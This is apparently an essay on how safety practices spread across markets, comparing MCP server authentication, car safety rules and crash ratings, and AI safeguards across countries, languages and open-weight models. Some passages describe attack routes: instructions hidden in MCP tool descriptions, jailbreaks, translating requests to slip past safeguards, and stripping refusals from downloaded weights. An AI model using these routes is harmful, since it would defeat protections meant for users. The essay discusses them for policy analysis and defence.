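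Other countries could at least read the board's public reports. A regulator without its own inspectors could learn from them that Huawei's software had problems, but not whether Huawei's rivals wrote better software, since Britain had no comparable centre for those companies.

### A common protocol for AI agents

An AI model can read a calendar or search a company's database only if someone connects it to these tools. Until recently, developers often wrote a separate connection for each pair of application and tool. Connecting 20 AI applications to 500 tools this way would take 10,000 connections. If they all follow one protocol, each application and each tool needs to support it only once, for a total of 520 implementations.

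The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, is the most successful attempt at a shared protocol for connecting AI applications to tools. The owner of a tool runs a program called an MCP server, which describes what the tool can do and carries out requests. An AI application that supports MCP can then use the tool. Some servers run on the user's computer, while remote servers work over the internet. A server may let an agent look up a fact or change customer records.

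Two Anthropic engineers, David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers, developed MCP in 2024, and the company released it that November for anyone to use (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026, *Two Years of MCP Builders*). Anthropic's rival OpenAI adopted it in 2025. That December, Anthropic gave the protocol to the new Agentic AI Foundation, which started with contributions from Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). The new foundation operates under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after open-source projects.

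Use of MCP has grown very fast. Soria Parra and Delimarsky report that developers downloaded its software libraries more than 700 million times in the 30 days to November 23, 2026, compared with just over 90 million in November 2025. As with open-weight models, downloads far outnumber users. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that people using OpenAI's ChatGPT made 98 times as many requests to tools through MCP in August 2026 as in January. The January level may have been low, but the figure shows that a rival's customers now use the protocol heavily.

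Anthropic's market share cannot explain this success, since ChatGPT had far more users than Claude when MCP came out. GitHub's *MCP joins the Linux Foundation* attributes the protocol's quick growth partly to its openness from the start. Network effects then helped, as each new server gave AI companies another reason to support MCP. Giving the protocol to a foundation probably reassured competitors that Anthropic would not change the rules to suit itself. Anthropic's decision to open MCP fits Katz and Shapiro's finding that weaker firms tend to favour compatibility.

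American companies' combined position in AI probably helped. Eight American companies each paid $350,000 for the top level of membership and the influence that comes with it, according to The Stack. They were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. A protocol with their support was likely to become a de facto standard. By October 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) had 305 members, including the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group. MCP is a strong example for American officials who hope the world will build on American specifications.

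### Security as an option

The first version of MCP left each developer to decide how a server should check who was connecting and what they were allowed to do. *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026) shows that the maintainers have since added rules in every major revision. In March 2025 they introduced a framework based on OAuth, the system behind many "log in with" buttons on websites. With OAuth, a user logs in to a service and approves an application's request. The application then receives a token that gives it limited access, without ever seeing the user's password. In June 2025 the maintainers added rules to stop a malicious server from obtaining tokens meant for another service. Further changes followed in November 2025 and July 2026.

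The Model Context Protocol specification, as it stood in October 2026, describes authorization as "OPTIONAL", so a server that admits everyone can still comply with the protocol. A remote server that supports authorization should follow the official method, and if it does, it must meet many detailed requirements. Some researchers describe OAuth as mandatory for remote servers, apparently because they misread these conditional requirements as applying to all of them.

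There is a case for leaving logins optional. A server that provides public weather forecasts does not need to identify its users, and a program that runs on the user's own computer can get its credentials in other ways. The maintainers could still require a login for any remote server that handles private data. This would be hard to enforce because the protocol's software cannot easily detect whether a database contains weather readings or medical records. Kale (2026) argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that the July 2026 version moves even more of the responsibility for enforcement from the protocol to companies and their developers.

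The US government has joined the effort to set standards for agents but has not made security compulsory. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which helps develop standards and publishes guidance, runs an AI Agent Standards Initiative through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The initiative aims for agents to work securely for their users and operate smoothly with one another, according to NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. The centre plans to use industry-led technical standards and open protocols to achieve this, while "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier", according to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* page.

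The initiative pursues both security and American leadership, and leadership may be much easier to achieve. If agents everywhere use protocols from American companies, the United States will have gained influence over how they connect, even if the servers don't check who is connecting. NIST can recommend better security and bring companies together to agree on it, but it is not a regulator and cannot order developers, in the United States or abroad, to put a login on a server.

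### How many servers check who is connecting

The largest careful count comes from Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*. The researchers, most of them at Fudan University in Shanghai, used two search engines that index internet-connected equipment and found 28,715 possible servers. They sent each one the protocol's opening message and kept the 7,973 that gave a valid answer. They checked a random 100 of these by hand, and all but one were real MCP servers.

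Of the 7,973 servers, 40.55 percent offered their tools without authentication, and 30.45 percent used OAuth. The other 29 percent relied on a fixed token or key, which works like a long password and usually remains valid until someone changes it.

The first figure somewhat overstates the danger. Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of the open servers, and most were tests or demonstrations that did not seem to contain anything sensitive. But one belonged to a company that had meant to keep it internal. The company had adopted the protocol but forgotten to restrict access, so anyone who connected could read more than 5,000 records, including customers' names, phone numbers and addresses.

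Other counts differ a good deal. Aleinikov (2026), a security engineer, reports in *MCP Server Security Best Practices & OAuth Guide (2026 Data)* that 53 percent of 8,774 remote servers had no authentication. The data came from a directory of servers, so the higher figure is not evidence that security worsened after the Fudan study. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports that 380 of 414 audited servers, or 91.8 percent, lacked OAuth, but this count includes servers protected by a fixed token or key. The comparable figure from Zhou and colleagues is 69.55 percent, which combines servers with no authentication and those with fixed credentials. The remaining gap probably comes from how the two teams found their servers.

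A server can use OAuth and still be insecure. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used it and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in all. In 96.6 percent of the servers, the flaws involved dynamic client registration, which lets an unfamiliar application register itself automatically. The 119 servers were about 5 percent of those with OAuth and not a random sample. The researchers needed servers with automatic registration to run their tests, and they had to leave out 316 that were behind strict company access controls. The servers they could not reach may well be safer.

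In July 2026 MCP's maintainers formally deprecated automatic registration, which means that they advise developers to stop using it and plan to remove it. It still works for now so that older software can connect. Like A5/2, the feature is hard to remove, although its maintainers did not make it weak on purpose, as A5/2's designers did. The more people use a protocol, the more products will break if its maintainers drop an old feature. MCP's maintainers now promise at least twelve months' notice, which gives developers time to adapt but keeps risky features in use longer.

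New versions of the protocol can reach developers very quickly. The four main software libraries supported the July 2026 version on the day of its release, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft endorsed it, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) project's announcement. But people who already run a server have to find time to update it. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) examined 8,401 projects from six online marketplaces and classed more than half as abandoned or of little value. If nobody maintains a server, better security rules in the specification will not help the people whose data it holds. The AI applications that connect to servers were also slow to change. Of these, 27.9 percent had adopted the newer method of connecting over the internet, and the older method remained common after the maintainers deprecated it.

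Hosting companies may be able to do more. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, tried to connect to 179 remote servers from two public directories in June 2025 and reached 76. Of these, 56 ran on Smithery, a commercial platform that puts its own login system in front of the servers it hosts. Of the Smithery servers, 53 required a login and the other three failed to connect properly. Of the 20 servers hosted elsewhere, ten required a login and seven were open to everyone.

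Sohail points out that careful developers may be more likely to choose Smithery, so the platform may be only partly responsible for the result. The sample is also small. But none of the 56 Smithery servers was open, and the platform's login system is a simple explanation. Similarly, the GSMA observed that operators mostly use the encryption defaults they receive. In both cases, a supplier with many customers can spread a protection by building it into its product. This supports part of the claim about market share, as long as the supplier chooses to turn the protection on.

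Such a default still leaves some risks. A login keeps strangers out but does not check whether the tools behind it are safe, and a malicious server can hide instructions for an AI agent in a tool's description. Sohail could scan only the seven open servers for such instructions and found nothing harmful. The login systems on the other servers also blocked the scanner, so anyone who wants to check their tools must first get permission to connect.

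## How car safety differed between markets

A car sold in Mexico does not have to work with one sold in Japan, as phones on different networks must, so carmakers can offer different levels of protection in different countries. They did so for decades. National law set the minimum, and in most countries that law drew on one of two sets of rules.

### American and UN rules

The United States' Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards first took effect in the late 1960s. Carmakers test their own cars and certify that they comply, and no official has to approve a model before it goes on sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) then buys cars from dealers and tests them. It bought 46 in 2021, according to the American Automotive Policy Council (2025), which lobbies for Ford, General Motors and Stellantis. A company whose cars fail may have to recall them and pay heavy fines.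 Carmakers must also report possible defects, a duty that Congress widened after Firestone tyres failed on Ford vehicles.

The other set, United Nations regulations under a 1958 Geneva agreement, relies on type approval. An independent body tests a new model, and a public authority approves it before it goes on sale, according to the German carmakers' association VDA. The revised agreement (European Commission, 2015) requires a country that applies a UN regulation to accept approvals from the other countries that apply it, but lets it keep its own rules as an alternative. If Germany and Japan both apply the regulation on headlamps, a headlamp with German approval needs no second test in Japan.

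American factories built about three-quarters of the world's motor vehicles in 1950 and nearly half in 1960. Their share had fallen well below half by the time the United States had federal standards to export, but the country was still the largest producer. Even so, most countries chose the UN system. The UN's 1958 Agreement had 62 parties by June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

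One reason is that other countries could join the UN system and vote on its rules, but could only copy the American standards, which were domestic law. Australia copied them at first, but all its current vehicle standards follow the UN regulations, as the American Automotive Policy Council concedes. Type approval probably also suits countries with small regulators, because a government that accepts UN approvals can rely on another country's checks. Copying the American standards gives a government only the text, without NHTSA's test programme or its power to order recalls.

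European law also helped spread the UN regulations. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania signed up to them between 1995 and 2002, shortly before joining the European Union, which uses many of them in its own law. That looks more like the Brussels effect than the influence of a dominant seller. American companies had large sales abroad, but many of the cars came from local subsidiaries, such as Opel in Germany and Holden in Australia, which designed them for local conditions, so those sales gave foreign governments little reason to adopt American rules. Canada, whose car market is closely tied to that of the United States, did follow the American standards.

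The UN system is less uniform than its number of parties suggests, because a country can join without accepting any of its regulations. Thailand and Viet Nam did so, according to the United Nations list of members, and Cambodia did the same in February 2026. Mongolia also joined in 2026 but accepted all 184 regulations.

VDA believes that self-certification bars the United States from joining the 1958 Agreement, but *The 58 Agreement* (2015), from the world carmakers' association OICA, explains that a country may keep self-certification as long as it also accepts UN approvals under the regulations it applies. South Korea joined and kept self-certification, but it neither issues nor accepts type approvals, according to the American Automotive Policy Council. NHTSA explained in the Federal Register (2000) that the United States stayed out because the forum was mainly European at first and because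 NHTSA's way of enforcing its standards did not allow it to accept foreign approvals. The United States instead helped to negotiate a parallel agreement in 1998, under which countries write global rules together but do not have to adopt them.

The spread of UN rules may not have made cars safer than American rules would have. A 2016 European Commission study, cited by the American Automotive Policy Council, found that cars in the United States and Europe protected people about equally well in front and side crashes. Several countries accept cars built to either set of rules. Teague's *The EU and U.S. May Standardize Vehicle Regulations Between Them* reports that the United States and the European Union have since announced that they intend to recognise each other's car standards. If they do, American standards will become more widely accepted in Europe through a trade deal.

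### The Tsuru and the Versa

On October 27, 2016, three safety organisations crashed two Nissans into each other at a test centre in Virginia. One was a 2016 Versa, the cheapest saloon Nissan sold in the United States, and the other was a 2015 Tsuru, its cheapest in Mexico. The three organisations were the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, and two New Car Assessment Programmes (NCAPs), which crash-test cars and publish ratings for buyers. Latin NCAP covers Latin America and the Caribbean, and Global NCAP supports NCAPs worldwide.

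Motor1 reports that the cars collided at 40 miles (64 kilometres) per hour, with half of each car's front overlapping the other. The Tsuru's structure collapsed into the driver's space, and the car had no airbags. According to IIHS's *Crash test*, a real driver of the Tsuru would very probably have suffered life-threatening injuries. The Versa protected its driver well. Nissan made both cars in Mexico, so a lack of skill or equipment in Mexican factories did not cause the difference.

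The Tsuru used a design from 1992. According to Autocar, it was involved in more than 4,000 deaths between 2007 and 2012. That figure is high partly because the Tsuru was very common. The crash test leaves little doubt that some of those killed would have survived in a better car, though the figure does not show how many.

Nissan already had an older design and had long since paid for the machinery to build it, so it did not have to develop a cheap foreign version by removing equipment from the Versa. Under the rule for choosing between one version and two, the fixed cost of a separate version was close to zero. A company in this position can keep selling the less safe product for many years, while replacing it would cost money.

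The day before the crash test, Nissan announced that it would stop making the Tsuru in May 2017. David Ward, the head of Global NCAP, called the decision "long overdue" and credited Latin NCAP and Mexican consumers, according to Latin NCAP's *Nissan Finally Take Zero Star Tsuru Out Of Production Following NCAP Campaign*. Latin NCAP had given the car zero stars three years earlier. Nissan did not cite the rating, although Motor1 thought it must have mattered because the car was still selling well and making money. Earlier in 2016, Mexico had also issued a rule that would phase in airbags and antilock brakes for new cars, and the Tsuru could not have met it without expensive changes. The publicity may have ended production sooner, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the coming rule.

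### Crash ratings in India and Brazil

In January 2014 Global NCAP published its first crash tests of Indian cars. It tested the basic versions, without airbags, of five popular small models: the Suzuki-Maruti Alto 800, Tata Nano, Ford Figo, Hyundai i10 and Volkswagen Polo. Together these models made up about a fifth of new car sales in India. All five cars got zero stars for protecting adults.

Airbags alone would not have made some of these cars safe, because the structures of the Alto, Nano and i10 gave way in the crash. Those of the Figo and Polo held. Volkswagen already knew how to protect Indian drivers, since European buyers expected airbags in a Polo. Within weeks of the test, it withdrew the version without airbags and fitted two as standard, years before Indian law required it. Global NCAP gave the new version four stars.

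Renault's Kwid, a small car launched in India in 2015, shows how much protection can vary under one model name. Global NCAP tested several versions in 2016 and gave them all zero stars, including one with a driver's airbag. After Renault made changes, the car got one star later that year. In 2017 the Kwid that Renault built for Brazil, with a stronger body and four airbags, earned three stars from Latin NCAP. The Indian and Brazilian cars were not tested identically, but their structures clearly differed.

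When Latin NCAP began testing cars in 2010, it gave a Volkswagen Gol one star without airbags and three stars with them. Brazilian law required carmakers to fit front airbags and antilock brakes to a growing share of new cars, and to all of them from January 2014. From then on, Volkswagen could not sell a new Gol without airbags in Brazil. It also stopped making its Kombi van there at the end of 2013, because adding the equipment to the 1950s design was impractical.

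In 2017 Latin NCAP gave zero stars to the Chevrolet Onix, Brazil's best-selling car, because it protected people badly when another vehicle struck its side. The Onix had the airbags that Brazilian law required, but the law did not yet require a side-impact test. General Motors, an American company with a leading position in Brazil, already knew how to pass such tests because American law had required them since the 1990s. It strengthened the Onix's sides only after Latin NCAP, an outside organisation, published the result, and the car earned three stars in early 2018.

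Carmakers usually responded to such results by saying that their cars were legal. Nissan defended its Datsun Go this way in 2014, after the car got zero stars in India. The Indian industry also complained that Global NCAP crashed cars at 64 kilometres per hour, while the legal test in Europe used 56. This was accurate about the law, but passing the legal test gave drivers little assurance, since real crashes often happen at higher speeds.

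Carmakers have a better argument about price. In 2022 R.C. Bhargava, the chairman of Maruti Suzuki, India's largest carmaker, opposed a plan to require six airbags because it would make small cars too expensive for people who now ride motorcycles. A motorcycle has no structure to protect a family in a crash, so even a cheap car with a zero-star safety rating may be safer. This argument works for the cheapest cars if the added equipment makes them unaffordable, but it doesn't explain why a company would sell a weaker Polo, which was never a car for the poorest buyers.

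India eventually made crash tests compulsory, for new models from October 2017 and for all models two years later. Its frontal test closely follows a UN regulation, although India has not joined the 1958 Agreement. By the end of 2021 all new cars also needed two front airbags. Some companies went beyond these requirements. Tata, whose Nano had scored zero in 2014, got five stars for its Nexon in 2018 and advertised the result widely. This case fits Nguyen's theory that safety can win customers quite well, although customers needed to see a rating.

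The practice of publishing crash ratings began in the United States with NHTSA in 1979. Governments, consumer groups, motoring clubs and charities spread it to Europe, and later to Latin America and India. American carmakers did not take the practice abroad with their cars, and the ratings embarrassed them in Brazil and India.

### The three-point seat belt

In 1959 the Swedish carmaker Volvo began fitting a new seat belt designed by its engineer Nils Bohlin. A single strap crossed the chest and hips and fastened beside the seat, so the wearer could close it with one hand. Volvo patented the belt but let every other carmaker use the design for free, and almost every car in the world now has it.

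Volvo made well under one percent of the world's cars, so its market share cannot explain why the three-point belt spread. The belt was cheap and easy to copy, and Volvo had good evidence that it worked from a study of 28,000 crashes in Sweden, which Bohlin presented in 1967. No one wearing the belt had died at speeds below about 60 miles per hour, while people without it had died at speeds as low as 12. Laws also pushed carmakers to adopt it. The United States required lap and shoulder belts in the front seats of new cars from 1968 and required the two to be joined in a single three-point belt from the 1974 model year.

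In the early 1980s, nearly every car on American roads had seat belts, but only about one driver in seven used them. At the end of 1984, New York introduced the first state law requiring adults to wear them. Other states followed, and by 1987 about 42 percent of Americans wore belts. The figure is now around 91 percent. Belt use has tended to be about ten percentage points higher in states where the police can stop a driver just for not wearing a belt than in states where they need another reason.

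Britain's figures are even clearer because the change was sudden. New British cars had been required to have front seat belts since the late 1960s, and by 1982, after years of advertising, about 40 percent of drivers wore them. Wearing them became compulsory on January 31, 1983, and the rate soon rose above 90 percent, although the cars and belts had not changed. The Australian state of Victoria had passed the first such law in 1970, and other governments learned from its results.

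American regulators once tried to build seat belt use into the car itself. Most 1974 models would not start until the people in the front seats had fastened their belts. Drivers hated the system, partly because a bag of shopping on the passenger seat could stop the car from starting, and Congress banned the requirement in October 1974. A manufacturer can make a safeguard hard to avoid, but customers who dislike it enough may get it removed.

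### Safety practices as a condition of approval

On June 24, 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulation approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. The rules cover what companies do as well as what they build. The forum voted twice on the same requirements, once under the 1958 Agreement and once under the 1998 Agreement, The Straits Times reported.

The 1998 version was established that day, but the 1958 version, Regulation No. 185, had still not taken effect in early December. The United Nations (2026) sent it to the 62 parties on July 30, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them, or at least 13, object within six months. That many objections are unlikely because those who voted in June were unanimous, and officials expect the regulation to enter into force in January 2027.

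A traditional brake regulation sets a pass-or-fail test of how far a car travels before it stops. Nobody can write such a test for every situation a driverless car will meet. The new rules therefore rely less on pass marks than on how the company manages safety, as Japan's representative explained in minutes collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

The manufacturer must have a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and reducing risks from the first design until the last vehicle leaves the road. Outside auditors check it periodically. The manufacturer must also write a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, supported by evidence from simulations, track tests and driving on real roads. The safety case must state where and in what conditions the vehicle will drive, for example only on dry motorways. The authority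 can ask for more tests if it is not convinced. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the American law firm Sidley, calls the safety case the draft's "center of gravity".

After the vehicle goes on sale, the manufacturer must monitor how it performs, investigate dangerous events and report them to the authorities. According to Gardner (2026), a British lawyer, the overall standard is that the vehicle must drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human driver.

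The UN forum has given these practices some of the advantages of a technical standard by making them a condition of approval. A company that wants to sell driverless cars in Japan or Germany must provide a safety case, just as it must fit headlamps. Under the 1958 Agreement, one approval covers sales in all the countries that apply the regulation, so a single audit can bring the same practice to many markets.

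Countries that receive the cars do not need the same expertise as the country that approves them. When Switzerland asked about this, Britain's representative answered that the competence requirements applied only to the authority granting the approval. This helps countries that have few specialists in automated driving, but a careless approval in one country can affect the others. Members have begun to address this risk, and in March 2026 they considered an amendment requiring organisations that audit management systems to meet an international standard for auditors, since UN regulations increasingly contain such audits, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

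A company could still produce an impressive safety case and ignore it in daily work. The American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had this weakness because its members assessed themselves. The driving rules are stronger because they combine outside audits with records from vehicles in use, so repeated accidents will count against a safety case that describes the car as safe. But no one yet knows how strictly authorities will apply the rules. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed more uniform audits and a recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The forum plans at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029.

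The United States and China are the largest markets for driverless taxis, with about 8,000 between them in 2025, but neither belongs to the 1958 Agreement on mutual recognition. Canada, India, Brazil and Mexico don't belong to it either. The United States, Canada and China voted for the 1998 version, but each decides for itself what to put into national law. A country that decides against it only has to explain why in writing, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026).

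China quickly published a mandatory national standard, on July 30, 2026, that builds on the global rules for automated driving and adds more detailed requirements. It applies to new types of vehicle from July 2027 and to all types a year later. According to *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026), by the state news agency Xinhua, China also led the drafting of the core of the global rules and supplied data from its own tests and roads. In this case, a large home market probably did help a country shape international rules, because it had vehicles on the road to learn from. But China used this experience in a committee of governments, and the rules will bind foreign companies only where a government adopts them.

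Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations. American law requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that requires a company to argue that its vehicle is safe. NHTSA has its own crash-reporting system for automated vehicles and proposed in March 2026 to continue it with lighter requirements (NHTSA, 2026).

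American companies that want to sell abroad may adopt the practices anyway. A robotaxi company that must run a safety management system for Europe and Japan would find it awkward to do its American engineering without one, since the same people write much of the software for all three markets. The United States would then be importing a safety practice from the countries it sells to.

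## AI safeguards across countries, languages and open-weight models

An AI company that runs its model on its own computers can add a safeguard once and protect users in Kenya the same day, whereas a carmaker has to fit airbags in every car it ships there. The AI company can leave Kenya out almost as easily, because it can usually tell which country a request comes from. So whether foreign users get the same protection depends on the company's decision and the kind of safeguard.

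### Three layers of protection

Developers train the first layer of safeguards into the model. They give it many examples of requests it should refuse or handle with care, and training adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its answers, until it usually does so. The model keeps this behaviour wherever it is used, though it may not work equally well in every language.

The second layer consists of separate programs that the provider runs around the model. A filter may block an answer about making a weapon, and monitoring looks for suspicious patterns across many conversations. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), calls these system-level safeguards, in contrast to model-level safeguards, which come from training. System-level safeguards also reach foreign users of a hosted service automatically, unless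 the provider switches them off for some countries.

The third layer, human follow-up, includes checking a user's age, referring someone in distress to a crisis line and reviewing suspicious accounts. This takes local work. An American helpline number is of little use to a teenager in Nairobi, so a company serving users in Kenya has to find a Kenyan helpline. It also has to accept Kenyan identity documents, hire reviewers who read Swahili and comply with Kenyan privacy law. *A European youth safety blueprint for AI chatbots*, published by OpenAI, links to Telefono Azzurro, an Italian children's helpline that the company has partnered with.

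Much of this work costs about the same whether a country has a thousand users or ten million. A large market share in a country makes local follow-up more affordable because the company can spread the cost over more users, but small countries, with fewer users, may have to wait.

### Grok and sexualised images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs of real people to show them in bikinis or lingerie. Grok, developed by Elon Musk's company xAI, produced sexualised pictures of women and children, according to DW. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok (Kurtenbach, 2026, *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*). Other governments demanded internal data or threatened to suspend X (*Undressed Images Spur Regulators*).

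X first limited image editing to paying users, but TechSpot (2026) reported that the limit applied only to requests made in public replies to Grok and that free users could still edit images on the desktop site and in the app.

On January 14, 2026, X announced that it would stop all users worldwide from using the Grok account to edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. It would also stop users from generating new pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear, but only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", which included Britain. Channels TV's *Musk's Grok Barred From Undressing Images After Global Backlash* (2026) adds that X now limited all image creation and editing through the Grok account to paying subscribers.

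The second restriction depends on where the user making the picture is, so it does not protect a woman in Britain if that user is in a country without such a law. X's announcement also covered only Grok on X and did not mention the separate Grok app.

X could easily block editing by location and keep a looser version where the law allowed it, so its worldwide limit on editing is harder to explain by law alone. Bad publicity and the threat of further bans probably deterred X from keeping a looser version, as happened with Nike's factories. Neither the location block nor the worldwide limit is good evidence that X's market share spread a safety practice, because X acted only after governments and the public objected.

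The product also did not yet match the announcement. On the afternoon of January 15, The Washington Times (2026) found that free users could still use Grok to change images.

### ChatGPT's protections for teenagers

OpenAI announced parental controls for ChatGPT in August 2025 and launched them the next month. A parent can set hours when a teenager can't use ChatGPT, switch off its memory, and get a notification if the system detects signs of acute distress. The company began introducing age prediction on January 20, 2026, according to Panzer's *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users* (2026). If the system estimates that an account probably belongs to someone under 18, ChatGPT limits sensitive material such as depictions of self-harm. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* explains that ChatGPT defaults to the safer version when the system is unsure of a user's age.

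OpenAI announced a delay only for the European Union, of some weeks, "to account for regional requirements". It probably meant European privacy law, since the system infers things about people from how they use their accounts. If so, strict privacy rules made the safeguard arrive later in Europe than in countries with weaker rules.

The pressure on OpenAI came largely from the United States. *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Ahead of Adult Content* reports that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating how chatbots affect children, and that families had sued over deaths, including a teenage boy's suicide. *AI Chatbots' Coming Age-Verification Headache*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, also points to laws in Britain and California that push companies towards age checks. When OpenAI responded by changing ChatGPT, teenagers in countries with no such law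 or lawsuit benefited too. This is good evidence for a modest version of the claim about market leaders. Lawsuits and laws pushed OpenAI to act, and ChatGPT's popularity abroad determined how many foreign teenagers the changes reached.

The options for correcting a wrong age estimate are less consistent. An adult whom the system mistakes for a teenager can prove their age through Persona, an identity-checking company, but OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* notes that this option is not available for every account. The opposite mistake, treating a 16-year-old as an adult, is harder to correct. Few teenagers will want to verify their age, and OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* says that a parent cannot do it for them.

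### Safety in ten languages

In 2025, AI safety institutes and other public bodies from eight countries and the European Union tested whether safeguards still work in languages other than English. Singapore led the exercise, and participants included Kenya, Japan and Britain. The tests covered English, French, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin, Cantonese, Malay, Farsi, Swahili and Telugu. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the results.

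The institutes tested two open-weight models, Gemma 2 from Google and Mistral Large from the French company Mistral. The results therefore reflect the models' trained behaviour more than any filters a provider might add. The English test set had 699 prompts about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (using specially written prompts to get around a model's safeguards). Some prompts described ordinary, harmless situations. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts in all, although they translated only part of the set into some languages.

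Another AI model and human annotators both judged whether each answer was acceptable, meaning safe and relevant. When they disagreed, the human verdict counted. On average, 85.1 percent of one model's answers were acceptable, compared with 73.7 percent of the other's. The published results do not show which model had which score.

Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, even in widely used ones such as Mandarin and Japanese, but no language scored more than about 10 to 15 percent below English. On privacy, however, English scored about 8 percent lower than the best language for one model and about 14 percent lower for the other.

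The two models were weakest against jailbreaking. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one of them gave acceptable answers only about half the time. In Swahili, their scores differed by up to 31 percentage points in a single category. A Kenyan who writes in Swahili may therefore improve the safety of the answers more by choosing the better model than by switching to English.

Models commonly failed by giving a warning and then some of the harmful information. The AI judge often accepted such answers. It disagreed with the human annotators on 18.9 percent of Japanese answers and 15 percent of Telugu ones. A company that relies on an AI judge to check its safeguards abroad could easily overestimate how well they work.

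Some answers were too garbled to be helpful or dangerous. Asked in Telugu whether a man in Yokohama was someone's biological parent, one model produced a barely comprehensible story about a film star. Models' poor Telugu may give people some accidental protection, but this will disappear as models learn the language better. Developers will then need to improve the models' refusals in Telugu to keep them as safe as before.

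Testing also takes local knowledge. Canada's institute ran the Cantonese tests and judged the answers from the viewpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt tested whether a model would help to violate the copyright of T.S. Eliot's "The Waste Land", but the copyright had already expired in Canada, so the prompt was not a valid test there. A translator could have translated it accurately without noticing the problem.

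The exercise cannot show whether the language gap is closing, because the institutes mostly ran each test once, with few annotators per language, on two models from 2024. To measure progress, they would have to give the same prompts to newer models. In July 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, still warned in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* that safety training can work less well outside English. It was most concerned about languages with little training data and prompts that mix languages. The report cites the joint test as an example, so it adds little evidence on whether newer models do better.

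Even a company that cares only about its home market has reason to fix these weaknesses, because an attacker in the United States can translate a request into whichever language gets past the safeguards. The weak A5/2 cipher similarly exposed phone users at home.

### What a download leaves behind

When someone downloads an open-weight model, its trained refusals come with it, because they are part of the same parameters as its knowledge of grammar or chemistry. The download does not include the provider's filters and monitoring, which are separate programs on the provider's computers. A licence may forbid harmful uses, but the developer cannot see who breaks it and has no user account to close.

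The developer of an open-weight model also can't easily correct a mistake after release. If OpenAI discovers a new jailbreak, it can update ChatGPT for everyone, but a company that downloaded an open-weight model last year will keep running the old version until it chooses to replace it. Once a model is widely distributed, its developer has less ability to restrict access, monitor use or update safeguards (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*).

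The people who run the copy can also remove its trained refusals or add protections. A bank that hosts its own model may well put filters around it, but the bank has to decide to do this and pay for it. The start-up in Nairobi that runs Qwen would likewise have to supply the second and third layers of protection itself.

In November, a joint report by US House committees found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy, but that much of this use was hard to track (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2026). If a developer found a dangerous flaw in its model, neither the developer nor the US government would have a list of users to warn.

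### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data before it releases a model. The Chinese company Moonshot AI did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it introduced in October 2026. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the model is a version of the earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the training done after a model's initial training.

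Moonshot noticed that the model was getting better at hacking as this training continued, although nobody had set out to teach it that. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how the company traced the improvement to security material in the model's general training data and to security tasks in a later stage of trial-and-error learning. Moonshot removed both but kept ordinary coding tasks.

Moonshot then compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with a version it had trained without these cuts. Each test involved a recently disclosed flaw in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had three attempts to exploit the flaw and run code of its choice. The uncut version solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, and the released version solved 81 percent. The older Kimi K3 had solved 33.3 percent, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases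 Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

The new training would have added about 57 percentage points if the cyberattack material had been left in. Removing it reduced the gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. The effect was small, probably because a model that is good at finding and repairing ordinary bugs has already learned much of what an attacker needs.

The method is harder to undo than trained refusals. Someone who removes a refusal can use a skill the model already has, but a missing skill has to be taught, which takes data, computing power and some expertise. The method also protects people in every country and language equally, since it does not depend on how anyone phrases a request.

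Moonshot said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It argued that its model was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that open models help defenders, such as organisations with old software that nobody has checked for flaws.

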